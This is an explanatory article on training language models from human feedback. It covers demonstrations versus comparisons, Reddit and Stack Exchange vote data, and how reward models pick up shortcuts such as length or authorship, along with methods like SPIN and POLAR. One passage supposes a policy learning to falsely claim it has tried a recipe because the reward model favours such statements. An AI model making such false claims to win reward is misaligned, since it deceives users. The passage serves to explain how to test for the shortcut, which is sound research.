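The Reddit users in the 61% comparison were summarising their own posts for an online audience, with no guidelines and no pay. The result therefore doesn't show that the model beat skilled writers, and we can infer little from it about how the model would have done against summaries by the study's trained annotators.

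The InstructGPT study gives some evidence that better demonstrations can make a large difference. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks with instructions added, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN version won about 30% of comparisons against the supervised model trained on annotators' demonstrations, and the T0 version won about 27%. Demonstrations for 13,000 well-chosen instructions produced a better model than a million examples of tasks that users seldom asked for. We can't tell how far another 33,000 demonstrations would have closed the gap with PPO.

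### Giving both methods the same budget

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the choice directly, in over 1,000 training runs. They gave each model a fixed number of examples, between 100 and 20,000, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none were demonstrations and the rest were comparisons. Each model trained on its demonstrations first and then on its comparisons using DPO. The main experiments used two base models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion.

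With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, a mixture worked best, often with about three comparisons for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. Comparisons alone did poorly. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

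These experiments assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. For mathematics and instruction following, the team then simulated demonstrations that cost from one-fifth as much as a comparison to ten times as much. Under most of these prices, it helped to buy some demonstrations first and spend the rest of the budget on comparisons. A larger share of demonstrations helped only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. The paper puts the cost of a human demonstration at one to two times that of a human comparison, but its own figures give 0.75 to 1.5 times, so a demonstration can be the cheaper of the two.

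People wrote the demonstrations for only one of the four tasks, so the study is better evidence about two kinds of training than about whether people should write answers or judge them.

| Task | Source of the demonstrations | Source of the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Reddit users | OpenAI's annotators |
| Helpfulness | Models' answers with the highest human ratings | Models' answers with the highest and lowest human ratings |
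| Following precise instructions | Language models | Language models |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o, keeping only correct solutions | Llama 3.1's answers, scored by GPT-4o |

For helpfulness, supervised fine-tuning and DPO both trained on answers that people had rated but not written. Supervised fine-tuning used only the best-rated answer, while DPO also used the worst-rated one as a contrast.

In the mathematics experiment, the Llama model that produced the candidate answers had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations. Even runs with no demonstrations in their budget depended on these, which made comparisons look somewhat cheaper than they were. However, the study did not test a separate reward model or repeated rounds of feedback, which might have made comparisons more useful.

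*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) reports simulations with mathematics data and the Llama family in which divisions of the annotation budget that worked well for small models also worked well for larger ones. The exact division mattered less as demonstrations became more expensive, so a team could base it partly on which kind of data is easier to collect.

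### What demonstrations can start

Annotators can only favour behaviour that appears in the answers they compare. If a model almost never solves a problem step by step, annotators will rarely see a step-by-step solution from it to reward, whereas a person can write one straight away.

Raghavendra and colleagues call the resulting difficulty a cold-start problem. Their base models often answered mathematics questions with just a word or a phrase, even when told to show numbered steps. Training directly on 10,000 comparisons produced longer answers, but many rambled and most did not follow the format. When a tenth or less of the budget went to demonstrations before the models trained on comparisons, results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved by 15 to 20%.

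One of their examples shows how the two kinds of data can work together. A pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of high heels combined, and the heels cost $33 and $66, so the boots cost $104. The base model simply answered $200. After training on 10,000 comparisons, it wrote numbered steps but repeated the same meaningless line until it stopped. After 1,000 demonstrations, it followed the format correctly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it got both the answer and the format right. The model learned the form of a solution from the demonstrations, and the comparisons seem to have improved its accuracy, though one problem can't establish that.

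Meta used demonstrations in a similar way to teach Llama 2 about time. It collected 1,000 examples of questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, each with the date of the question and the date of the event. In dozens of informal tests, the model organised its knowledge by date and answered as if it were living at the time specified.

A model doesn't always need demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Raghavendra and colleagues note that DeepSeek had improved a base model's reasoning with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. This works only if the base model produces useful reasoning at least sometimes. The models that Raghavendra and colleagues trained may also have struggled partly because the comparisons showed another model's answers, which were unlike anything the base models would have written.

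### Who writes the demonstrations now?

The choice between writing and judging changes when a language model can do either. In the *Synthetic Data & Distillation* chapter of his textbook, Lambert writes that model-written answers have "largely won" for supervised fine-tuning. Stronger models now write better answers than most people can at scale, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. He dates the change to GPT-4-level models, because earlier ones such as Llama 2 were too unreliable to produce or check training data.

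Cost is a major reason to have people judge answers instead of writing them. In early 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration from GPT-4o. They estimated that a human-written one would cost at least $0.50, at least 200 times as much. Their models learned about as well from GPT-4o's solutions as from human-written solutions to the same problems.

Datasets have grown accordingly. Alpaca, an early set of model-written demonstrations (2023), has 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset (2025), has more than a million examples and about 10 billion tokens. Its examples average thousands of tokens each, far more than a person would write for a dollar.

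Imitation still has limits when a stronger model writes the answers instead of people. The model being trained can copy the stronger model's mistakes, and it is limited by that model's ability rather than by the annotators' skill. A company training the strongest model available has no better one to copy. Model collapse is also a risk, but Lambert argues that it mainly happens when a single model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. Teams can largely avoid it by using several models, filtering their answers and mixing in human text.

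For preference data, Lambert reports that academic studies find AI annotators' judgments work about as well as people's, yet leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Companies might have good private evidence that it is one, or they might need people mainly for difficult tasks that academic studies seldom cover.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost, on helpfulness and summarisation. Synthetic data produced high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data matched it on helpfulness only with a budget about 100 times larger, and did not match it on summarisation at any budget they tried. One widely used source of human data also did much worse than another, even after the team restricted the subject matter and removed duplicates, so a poor result with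 one human dataset may be due more to how the data was collected than to human judgment.

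## What happens when human-written answers are among those compared?

Researchers can still include human-written answers in the comparisons. Many already have some, because a dataset for supervised fine-tuning contains a human answer for each instruction. Stiennon and colleagues used their Reddit reference summaries this way, and their appendix lists the sources of both summaries in nearly every comparison. The references made some comparisons easier to judge and gave the team a fixed standard to measure against. But human-written references can be poor, as the team found with summaries of news articles.

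### What the Reddit dataset contains

The team trained its reward models in four rounds, each time on all the comparisons collected so far. The comparisons included the references and summaries from supervised models, policies trained with PPO, and best-of-N sampling. For best-of-N sampling, the team drew N summaries (from 8 to 512) from a supervised model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

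The table groups the comparisons by the source of the two summaries. Its figures are sums of the appendix's entries, which total 64,709, 123 fewer than the 64,832 comparisons the team reports.

| Summaries compared | First reward model | Added for the final reward model | Final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and model | 5,404 (50%) | 4,553 (26%) | 28,242 (44%) |
| Two from the same policy | 5,386 (50%) | 10,099 (57%) | 26,831 (41%) |
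| Two from different policies | 0 | 2,912 (17%) | 9,636 (15%) |
| Total | 10,790 | 17,564 | 64,709 |

In each of the first three rounds, about half of the comparisons had a reference summary on one side. Only a quarter of those added in the last round did. Almost half of the additions (8,293) compared two summaries written by the same policy, and these all came from two PPO policies.

The references were also mostly compared with weak summaries. In about three-quarters of the comparisons with a reference, the other summary came from a supervised model without best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. Only 2,288 comparisons, or 3.5% of the dataset, were between a reference and a summary from a PPO policy.

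The team chose policies as the project went along rather than planning this mix, and it thinks a simpler, more systematic approach would probably give similar results. A reviewer of the conference version, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (NeurIPS 2020), asked for more analysis of how the quality and diversity of the training pairs affect the reward model. The study varied the number of comparisons and the size of the reward model but not the mix, so its results don't show whether the references helped.

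### Easy and hard comparisons

The researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with a human-written reference, and about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same PPO policy. The first comparison was often easy because the team had sampled the supervised model's summaries at a high temperature, which makes obvious mistakes more likely. Two summaries from a well-trained policy tend to be good in similar ways, so they are harder to rank.

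Agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient annotators on the easiest ones. This is slightly wider than the researchers' own 15-point range, but part of it is due to differences in annotators' skill, so the researchers' range better indicates how much agreement depends on the pair of answers being compared. Across the training data, annotators agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

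The team also measured agreement on pairs in which both summaries came from the same model at the same temperature. The table shows how often each judge's choice matched an annotator's. For ROUGE, the choice is the summary that shares more words with the reference. In the last column, it is the summary to which a supervised model assigns the higher probability.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Another annotator | Larger reward model | ROUGE | Supervised model's probability |
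|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 69% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 71% | 70% | 57% | 54% |
| Trained with feedback, 6.7 billion | 60% | 62% | 50% | 47% |

The 60% in the bottom row has a standard error of 6 points, but the figures in the other columns also fall. The two automatic measures did somewhat better than chance on the supervised models' summaries but no better than chance on the feedback model's. So a crude measure that looks useful on easy comparisons can fail on harder ones.

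This creates a tradeoff for dataset builders. If disagreement is spread evenly over the pairs, an agreement rate of 80% on the easier pairs means each judge sides with the majority about 89% of the time, while a rate of 65% on the harder pairs means about 77%. The harder pairs therefore have about twice as many labels that go against the majority. But the easier pairs mostly train the reward model to distinguish competent summaries from botched ones, and the policy soon stops producing botched ones.

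After that, training depends on small differences in score. In the main runs the team set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.05. At that value, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring summary by about 7 for every 0.1 points between the two scores. If the reward model ranks two closely scored summaries wrongly, training favours the worse one, and cleaner labels on easy pairs do little to prevent this.

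Researchers can also make the labels on hard pairs more reliable by collecting several judgments of each. When the team took the most common choice of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But this takes three judgments per comparison, and the team usually preferred to label more comparisons once each.

Leaving out comparisons in which annotators had little confidence made the reward model worse, although these comparisons improved it less than confident ones did. Dropping the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. Noisy labels can still be informative, at least in a dataset of this size.

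### References as a fixed standard

Annotators' standards can change during a long project, as they gain experience and new people join. If annotators like the summaries from March's policy more than they liked those from January's, the policy may have improved, or the annotators may have become more lenient.

To help tell these apart, the team included comparisons between a supervised model and the references in most batches. Neither the supervised model nor the references improve with training, so a change in how often annotators prefer the references suggests that the annotators have changed. That rate stayed roughly constant, apart from random variation.

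The check can only detect fairly large shifts. With 400 such comparisons in a batch, for example, the standard error of the rate would be about 2.5 percentage points, so a shift of 2 or 3 points would not stand out. The check would also miss a change that affected both kinds of summary equally, such as a greater tolerance for spelling mistakes. A saved set of model summaries would also work as the fixed text, in place of human-written ones.

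Comparing models with the same human-written references also lets researchers estimate how two models would do against each other without comparing them directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the smaller feedback model's 61% win rate against the references puts it 0.45 points above them, and the 43% win rate of the supervised model ten times its size puts that model 0.28 points below. The feedback model should then beat the supervised one in about 67% of direct comparisons. This is an estimate because it assumes that each model's advantage or disadvantage is the same on every post.

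The team also shifted its reward scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero, and InstructGPT's developers did the same with annotators' demonstrations. For example, if the references average 2.3, every score drops by 2.3, and a summary that scored 3.1 now scores 0.8.

After the shift, a positive score means that a summary scores higher than the human-written references do on average, but it may still score lower than the reference for the same post. Suppose the references for two posts score 1.2 and −1.2. If the model's summary of each post scores 0.5, it is worse than the reference on the first post and better on the second. To compare a summary with the reference for the same post, researchers need to subtract the reference's score from the summary's.

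### When the reference is a bad answer

A score of 0 means an answer is about as good as the average human answer, which may not be very good. In the news dataset CNN/DailyMail, the human-written reference summaries scored 5.54 out of 7, lower than the 6.23 for the articles' first three sentences.

Length explains part of the difference. The references averaged 314 characters, and the three-sentence summaries averaged 475. Among the three-sentence summaries, every extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.34 points higher. Shortening them by 161 characters to match the references would therefore lower their rating by about 0.55 points, which gives the team's corrected figure of 5.68.

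The result depends on which side we adjust for length. Among the references, an extra 100 characters was associated with 0.14 more points, so lengthening them to 475 characters would raise their rating to 5.77, still below 6.23. By these two calculations, length accounts for between a third and four-fifths of the gap.

A small number of very bad references explains much of the result. In 20 of 143 cases, annotators rated the three sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference, while they rated the reference higher by a similar margin in only 7. Excluding those 20 cases would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5 points. The researchers examined the 20 references and found that 13 left out a key point and 10 added information, so at least three did both.

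A model can even do better than the flawed answers it learned from. T5, a Google model fine-tuned on these references, scored 5.92 with summaries of almost the same length. It also stayed closer to the articles, with about 69% of the adjacent word pairs in its summaries following the article's text, compared with 37% for the references. This may be because a model can't predict facts that are missing from the article, so it learns the usual form of a reference without reproducing all of its faults.

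Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the CNN/DailyMail dataset had systematic problems that should rule it out for serious research. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that using news sites' highlights as reference summaries is potentially problematic. Researchers who have annotators judge the references can discover such faults, but those who assume that the human answer is better will train their reward model to favour the faults. Even with careful annotators, a reward model could learn to score answers by who wrote them instead of how good they are.

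### Datasets in which people wrote every answer

Researchers can avoid mixing human and model text by using data from online forums, where people write the answers and other people vote on them. Researchers don't have to pay the writers or voters, the questions are ones people wanted to ask, and the answers come from people with relevant experience. But the voters don't follow annotation guidelines, and researchers have to decide how to turn their votes into comparisons.

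The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Ethayarajh and colleagues released in 2022, contains 385,563 comparisons from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), each comparison pairs a post containing a question or instruction with two top-level comments that people wrote in reply. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes.

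A higher score doesn't always indicate a better comment, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. The dataset therefore includes a comparison only if the higher-scoring comment was not posted before the other. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) contrasts this with ELI5, an older Reddit dataset that doesn't use posting times.

Suppose a question about baking receives three comments:

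| Posted | Score |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | 50 |
| 10:00 | 20 |
| 11:00 | 35 |

Only the 10:00 and 11:00 comments form a comparison, and the 11:00 comment is the chosen answer. The 9:00 comment may well be the best of the three, but its higher score could come from being posted earlier, so the rule leaves out both comparisons that include it.

*Data Checklist* (2024) describes the condition in reverse, with the preferred comment written no later than the other. That version would keep the advantage of posting early, which the rule is meant to remove.

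The rule removes one advantage, but votes still aren't equivalent to an annotator's comparison. An annotator reads both answers before picking one, whereas a Reddit user can vote for a comment without ever seeing the other, and the two comments may have had different voters. Readers may also upvote a joke or an opinion they share. Because the chosen comment is usually the later one, its writer may have read the rejected comment and improved on it, or replied to it in a way that makes little sense without it.

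Vote scores of 200 and 10 are stronger evidence of a preference than scores of 11 and 10, but a standard dataset of chosen and rejected answers records both pairs the same way. *VPO* (2024) describes a training method that uses the two scores to set a target probability for each comparison, so a close vote doesn't have to count as a certain win. Its experiments use at most five comparisons per post, which stops posts with many comments from dominating the data.

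A reward model could also use length as a shortcut. *Data Checklist* tests how much information a model can use to predict which of two SHP comments voters preferred. The comments contained useful information beyond their difference in length, so voters were not simply rewarding longer text. But some of the information was available only from the relative lengths, and a reward model trained on SHP can lower its training loss by using it.

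A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, contains between 1 and 10 million entries and adds data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

### Learning from Stack Exchange votes

Anthropic had already used Stack Exchange on a large scale. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer the score

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

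Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. For each question, the team then sampled two answers with different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as better, which produced 5.8 million training comparisons.

Because of the logarithm, an answer usually needs about twice as many votes to gain a point, and acceptance counts for as much as doubling the votes. An accepted answer with 10 upvotes and an unaccepted one with 20 both score 4, so they can't form a comparison. Because scores are rounded, unaccepted answers with 10 and 11 upvotes score 3 and 4 and can form a comparison, while those with 100 and 120 both score 7 and can't.

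On Stack Exchange, the accepted answer adds the judgment of someone who may have tried the advice, but who may also have accepted the first answer that worked and never looked at later ones. The team describes no correction for posting time there. It also collected 1.1 million comparisons from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes was preferred, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia, where the preferred text was the version after an editor reverted suspected vandalism.

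Askell and colleagues used these votes for initial training rather than as a replacement for annotators. They trained a reward model first on the public data and then on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as the Reddit summary comparisons. With 500 task-specific comparisons, the initial training clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, large models still benefited, but less.

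When the first stage trained the model only on comparisons based on votes, it helped if there was very little later data, but with more data it did worse than having no first stage. The team fixed this by also training the model to imitate the preferred text. They suspect that without this, the model learned trivial features such as length and word frequency. The human-written answers were therefore useful as examples to imitate as well as candidates to compare.

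The team also got better results when it split each comparison into two. If answer A had beaten answer B, the model learned to score A higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and to do the opposite for B. Compared with ordinary rankings, this raised average accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 task-specific comparisons and 2 points with 5,000.

A likely reason is that voters rank answers differently from the people who judge the later task, so the model has to unlearn part of the first ranking. The team tested this by teaching models an arbitrary order of 676 letter pairs, first in a scrambled version and then in the correct one. The more scrambled the first version was, the more slowly the models learned the second, and when it was scrambled enough, they did worse than models with no earlier training.

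### Which forum's votes work best?

More recent work has used more comparisons and somewhat larger models. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared data from three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting reward models on RewardBench and on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from language models. The team included ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, as a reference point.

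| Training data or model | Chatbot Arena votes | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 83.3% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 89.8% |

Stack Exchange was the best of the three forums on both tests. The model trained only on mathematics did about as well, even though chatbot users also ask about other subjects. This suggests that the model learned general signs of a good answer from the votes, as well as facts about the subject. Reddit's weak result doesn't show that SHP is a poor dataset, because the team formed pairs from answers with different net votes and describes no rule about posting times.

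The team then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. More data made models of every size better at spotting answers with deliberate errors or irrelevant content. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the largest model improved consistently and the smallest did not improve on any test. More data did not clearly improve models of any size on tests of the general preferences of people or GPT-4.

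Length may be part of the explanation. Early in training, the model picked the answer voters preferred in 82% of the pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 57% of those where it was shorter. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose. The model seems to have started by favoring longer answers, which worked for most pairs, and then needed many more examples to learn when that failed.

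Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the model came to rely less on length while chatbot users and GPT-4 continued to favor longer answers. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but extra training data still didn't help. Forum voters may want different things from an answer than chatbot users do.

Forum votes were most useful when the team had little other data. The team trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on annotators' comparisons, with and without a stage of training on forum votes. With about 7,000 comparisons, the forum stage raised accuracy on OffsetBias, a test with well-written but wrong answers, from 83.1% to 89.8%. With about 800,000 comparisons, accuracy was 87.9% without the forum stage and 87.5% with it.

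The benefit also carried over to reinforcement learning. The team trained QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, separately against two reward models, only one of which had first been trained on forum votes. The version trained against that one scored higher on all five of the team's internal tests, by 1.1 points on open questions and up to 7.9 points on code. The team modelled these tests on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers.

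## Does a human-against-model comparison teach quality or authorship?

When an annotator compares a human-written answer with a model's, the verdict shows which answer was better and whether a person or a model wrote it. If people usually write the better answer, a reward model can predict most verdicts by recognising human writing, so its training loss can fall even if it learns nothing about quality.

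### A reward model that scores only authorship

Suppose annotators compare 1,000 human-written bear stories with 1,000 stories from the policy, in pairs, and prefer the human story 90% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model uses a single feature, whether a person wrote the story. It then has one score for all human stories and another for all model stories, and training can only change the gap between them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting gap is the one that predicts a 90% chance of a human win:

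gap = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20

This reward model agrees with the annotators 90% of the time. Its average loss is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325, less than half of the 0.693 it would get by giving every story the same score.

During reinforcement learning, however, the policy writes all the stories. One sample may tell the whole story well and another may leave the bear stranded at the beach, but both get the same score, so the reward doesn't train the policy to favor the better one.

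In practice some of the policy's stories would look more human than others, and training would favour those. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of ln 9 multiplies the odds of a human-looking story by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Even if the policy wrote such a story only once in a million samples before training, the best policy under this reward would write almost nothing else. Whether the stories improved would depend on what made them look human, which could be a sensible plot or typos and slang.

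The shortcut lowers the loss more when the verdicts are more one-sided:

| Human answers win | Best-fitting gap | Loss using authorship alone | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

In the 2020 summarisation study, annotators preferred the Reddit references to a large supervised model's summaries about 57% of the time, so the shortcut of scoring by authorship would lower the loss by only 0.01. The danger is greatest when researchers assume that the human answer is better without asking annotators. Human answers then win 100% of the time, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of human and model answers grows.

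Once a reward model has learned authorship, the training signal for anything else also gets weaker. With a score gap of 2.20 in favor of the human story, the gradient on that gap has size 0.1 when the human story won and 0.9 when the model's story won. The 10% of comparisons that the model's story won therefore have as much total influence as the other 90%. These are the comparisons that could teach the reward model about quality, but there are few of them, and some may be annotators' mistakes.

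### When the model's answers usually win

If annotators prefer the model's answers 90% of the time, the same arithmetic gives the model's answers the higher score. The policy then gets a high score for almost anything it writes, and training pushes it to sound even more like a language model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists features that reward models can favour regardless of how helpful an answer is, including length, many paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks. Language models often write in several paragraphs and use bold text.

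Something similar can happen when one language model usually beats the others. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) studied judge models, which are language models trained to pick the better of two answers. GPT-4 had written most of the chosen answers in the training data of many such judges, and its answers tended to be long. On test cases with a long but wrong answer, three of these judges (PandaLM, AutoJ and the smaller Prometheus 2) picked the right answer 0%, 12% and 18% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

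Reward models can separate human text from model text so well that they work as detectors. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) compared an existing reward model's scores for human-written stories and GPT-4 stories. If we draw one of each at random, the GPT-4 story scores higher 92.8% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the reward model had learned authorship, because developers train models like GPT-4 to write text that people prefer, and its stories may have deserved their scores. The team gives much the same explanation. But the researchers then trained the reward model further on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, always treating ChatGPT's answer as the chosen one. They also added human text that Llama 3 had partly rephrased, which the reward model learned to score between the other two. After this training, the detection figure rose to 98.8%.

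The detector also worked on text from models whose answers it had not trained on. It averaged 98.6% on three kinds of text from Claude 3 Opus, but only 75% to 86% on the same kinds from Gemini Pro. So a reward model can easily learn authorship from the ordinary loss, and what it learns often carries over to new models.

### When the shortcut does harm, and how to test for it

A reward model that learns to recognise authorship instead of quality is harmless if one author's answers are usually better and the policy can learn the features that distinguish them. Suppose human bear stories win because they always include the seal, which the policy often leaves out. A reward model that recognises human stories by the seal would teach the policy to include it.

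Suppose the human answers come from a cooking forum, where people often mention that they have tried a recipe themselves. Coming from a person, this can be a sign that the answer is reliable. But the policy has never cooked anything, so a reward model that favors such statements would teach it to make false claims.

Researchers can test for the shortcut by measuring accuracy on pairs in which both answers have the same author. The authorship-only reward model from the bear example would get 50% on these pairs, which is chance. If these pairs made up half of a test set, its overall accuracy would be 70%. That is ordinary for a reward model, so researchers who look only at the average could miss the problem. They can also check the pairs won by the author that usually loses, because this reward model would get all of them wrong.

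People also find same-author pairs harder to judge, so researchers should compare the reward model's accuracy with how often annotators agree on the same pairs. In the 2020 summarisation study, when the same feedback-trained policy had written both summaries, the reward model agreed with annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. It must therefore have learned more than how to tell a human-written reference from a model's summary.

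### Author shortcuts in preference datasets

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models. Models wrote all the candidate answers, but a reward model can still learn which model wrote an answer. They trained a reward model based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 25 random subsets of about 58,000 comparisons, with each comparison appearing in 20 subsets. They could then measure how much training on a comparison improved the reward models' predictions of it, and identify which features of the answers were associated with the difference.

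Apart from the strength of the user's preference, the clearest predictor of memorisation was which models had written the two answers. The reward models consistently scored some models' answers higher, roughly in line with those models' popularity among users. When a user preferred an unpopular model's answer, the reward models did somewhat worse on that comparison if they had trained on it and much worse if they hadn't. They had apparently learned to give certain models' answers higher scores and then memorised the exceptions.

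The reward models also did worse when one model had written both answers, especially on comparisons from their own training data. The shortcut would produce this result, but so could other differences between the pairs. In PRISM, users first compare answers from different models, then continue the conversation by comparing two answers from a single model. The same-author pairs therefore come from later in the conversation, and their answers may be closer in quality. Verhoeven and colleagues also caution that their method finds associations, not causes.

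The team repeated the analysis on a dataset called Community Alignment, in which one model wrote all four answers shown to the user. The reward models couldn't use the writer's identity as a shortcut, but they picked up a different quirk of the dataset. They did much worse on unseen comparisons from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models also relied too much on length in both datasets.

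*One Bias After Another* (2026) looks for a similar effect in existing reward models. It compares the scores they give a text with how predictable that text is to ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Answers from these families are common in popular preference datasets, and the paper suggests that reward models trained on such data may favour a recognisable style over quality.

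### Using human authorship as the label

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) deliberately uses authorship as the label. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with a model already trained on demonstrations. The model writes an answer to each instruction, and SPIN labels the demonstration as chosen and the model's answer as rejected, without an annotator. The model trains on these pairs, writes new answers, and repeats the process.

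The training objective, which closely resembles the DPO loss, is to minimise

L(θ) = E[ℓ(λ log [p_θ(y|x) / p_t(y|x)] − λ log [p_θ(y′|x) / p_t(y′|x)])], where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the instruction, y is the demonstration, and y′ is an answer from the previous version of the model, p_t. The version in training is p_θ, and λ is a positive constant. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the demonstration relative to that of the model's own answer.

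SPIN avoids the problem of a reward model that learns only authorship, because it has no separate reward model. SPIN trains the policy itself to separate the demonstrations from its own answers, and the policy can do this only by making answers like the demonstrations more probable and answers like its own less probable.

Training stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. A pair with story A as the demonstration and story B as the model's answer is then as likely as the reverse. Any change that lowers the loss on one pair raises it on the other by at least as much. For example, if the term inside ℓ is 1 for the first pair, it is −1 for the reverse. The losses are 0.313 and 1.313, and their average of 0.813 is higher than the 0.693 from making no change.

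Chen and colleagues also derive how far the model moves in each round, assuming that training reaches the best possible result and that the model can represent it:

p_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) × [p_data(y|x) / p_t(y|x)]^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of the demonstrations. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations give the bear story a happy ending, compared with 50% of the model's stories. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 67% after one round, 74% after two and 77% after three. It gets closer and closer to 80% but never goes past it.

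SPIN therefore can't take the model beyond its demonstrations, and like supervised fine-tuning, it trains the model to copy the careless ones too. If the model writes a better kind of answer than any person did, SPIN still treats that answer as the rejected one and makes it less likely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits performance.

The SPIN experiments used 50,000 instructions from a dataset that the 7-billion-parameter model had already trained on. The model's average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and the gains then shrank towards zero. More supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than 1%. After two rounds, SPIN's average exceeded that of a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

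But the "human" answers in these experiments came from UltraChat200k, a selection of dialogues written by OpenAI's models. The results therefore show that a model can learn by telling its own answers apart from another model's, but they are only indirect evidence about human writing.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to separate quality from authorship. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the original model invented exact percentages. The target answer began with a disclaimer about having no access to current data, then gave buses as the most popular choice. After one round of SPIN, the model dropped the percentages and also began with a disclaimer about its data. Dropping the invented figures was an improvement, but the disclaimer could reflect either honesty or a habit of OpenAI's models, and SPIN's label doesn't distinguish between the two.

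### Training a reward model to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also train on authorship in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, but without treating any author as better than another. In their method, POLAR, the reward model takes an instruction and two answers and scores how similar the second answer is to the first.

In the first stage of training, the team picks two policies, A and B, from a large pool of language models. It samples two answers from A and one from B, and trains the reward model with the loss

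−log sigmoid(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁))

The reward model learns to give a higher score when both answers come from the same policy. Any model in the pool can take either role, so the reward model can't lower its loss by always favouring one writer. This stage needs no human judgments.

People first take part in the second stage, where they rank three answers from a single policy. The best answer becomes the example, and the reward model compares the other two with it, learning to score the second-best above the worst. Because all three answers come from the same policy, the reward model can't use authorship to predict the ranking.

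During reinforcement learning, POLAR scores each of the policy's answers against an example written by a person or a strong model. Dou and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on four policies and 20 benchmarks. Training with it raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 47.4 to 56.3, while a conventional 72-billion-parameter reward model built on forum votes raised it to only 49.6.

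POLAR-7B also predicted human rankings well. Given the top-ranked answer as the example, it correctly placed the second answer above the third for 81.0% of science and technical questions, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model. The team tested the existing models with and without the example in their prompt and kept the better result. But those models had not been trained to use an example, so the comparison still favours POLAR.

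The team also tested what each part of the method contributes, using an 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 model as the policy and reward models with 7 billion parameters:

| Training of the policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the examples | 56.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, conventional reward model | 59.7 |
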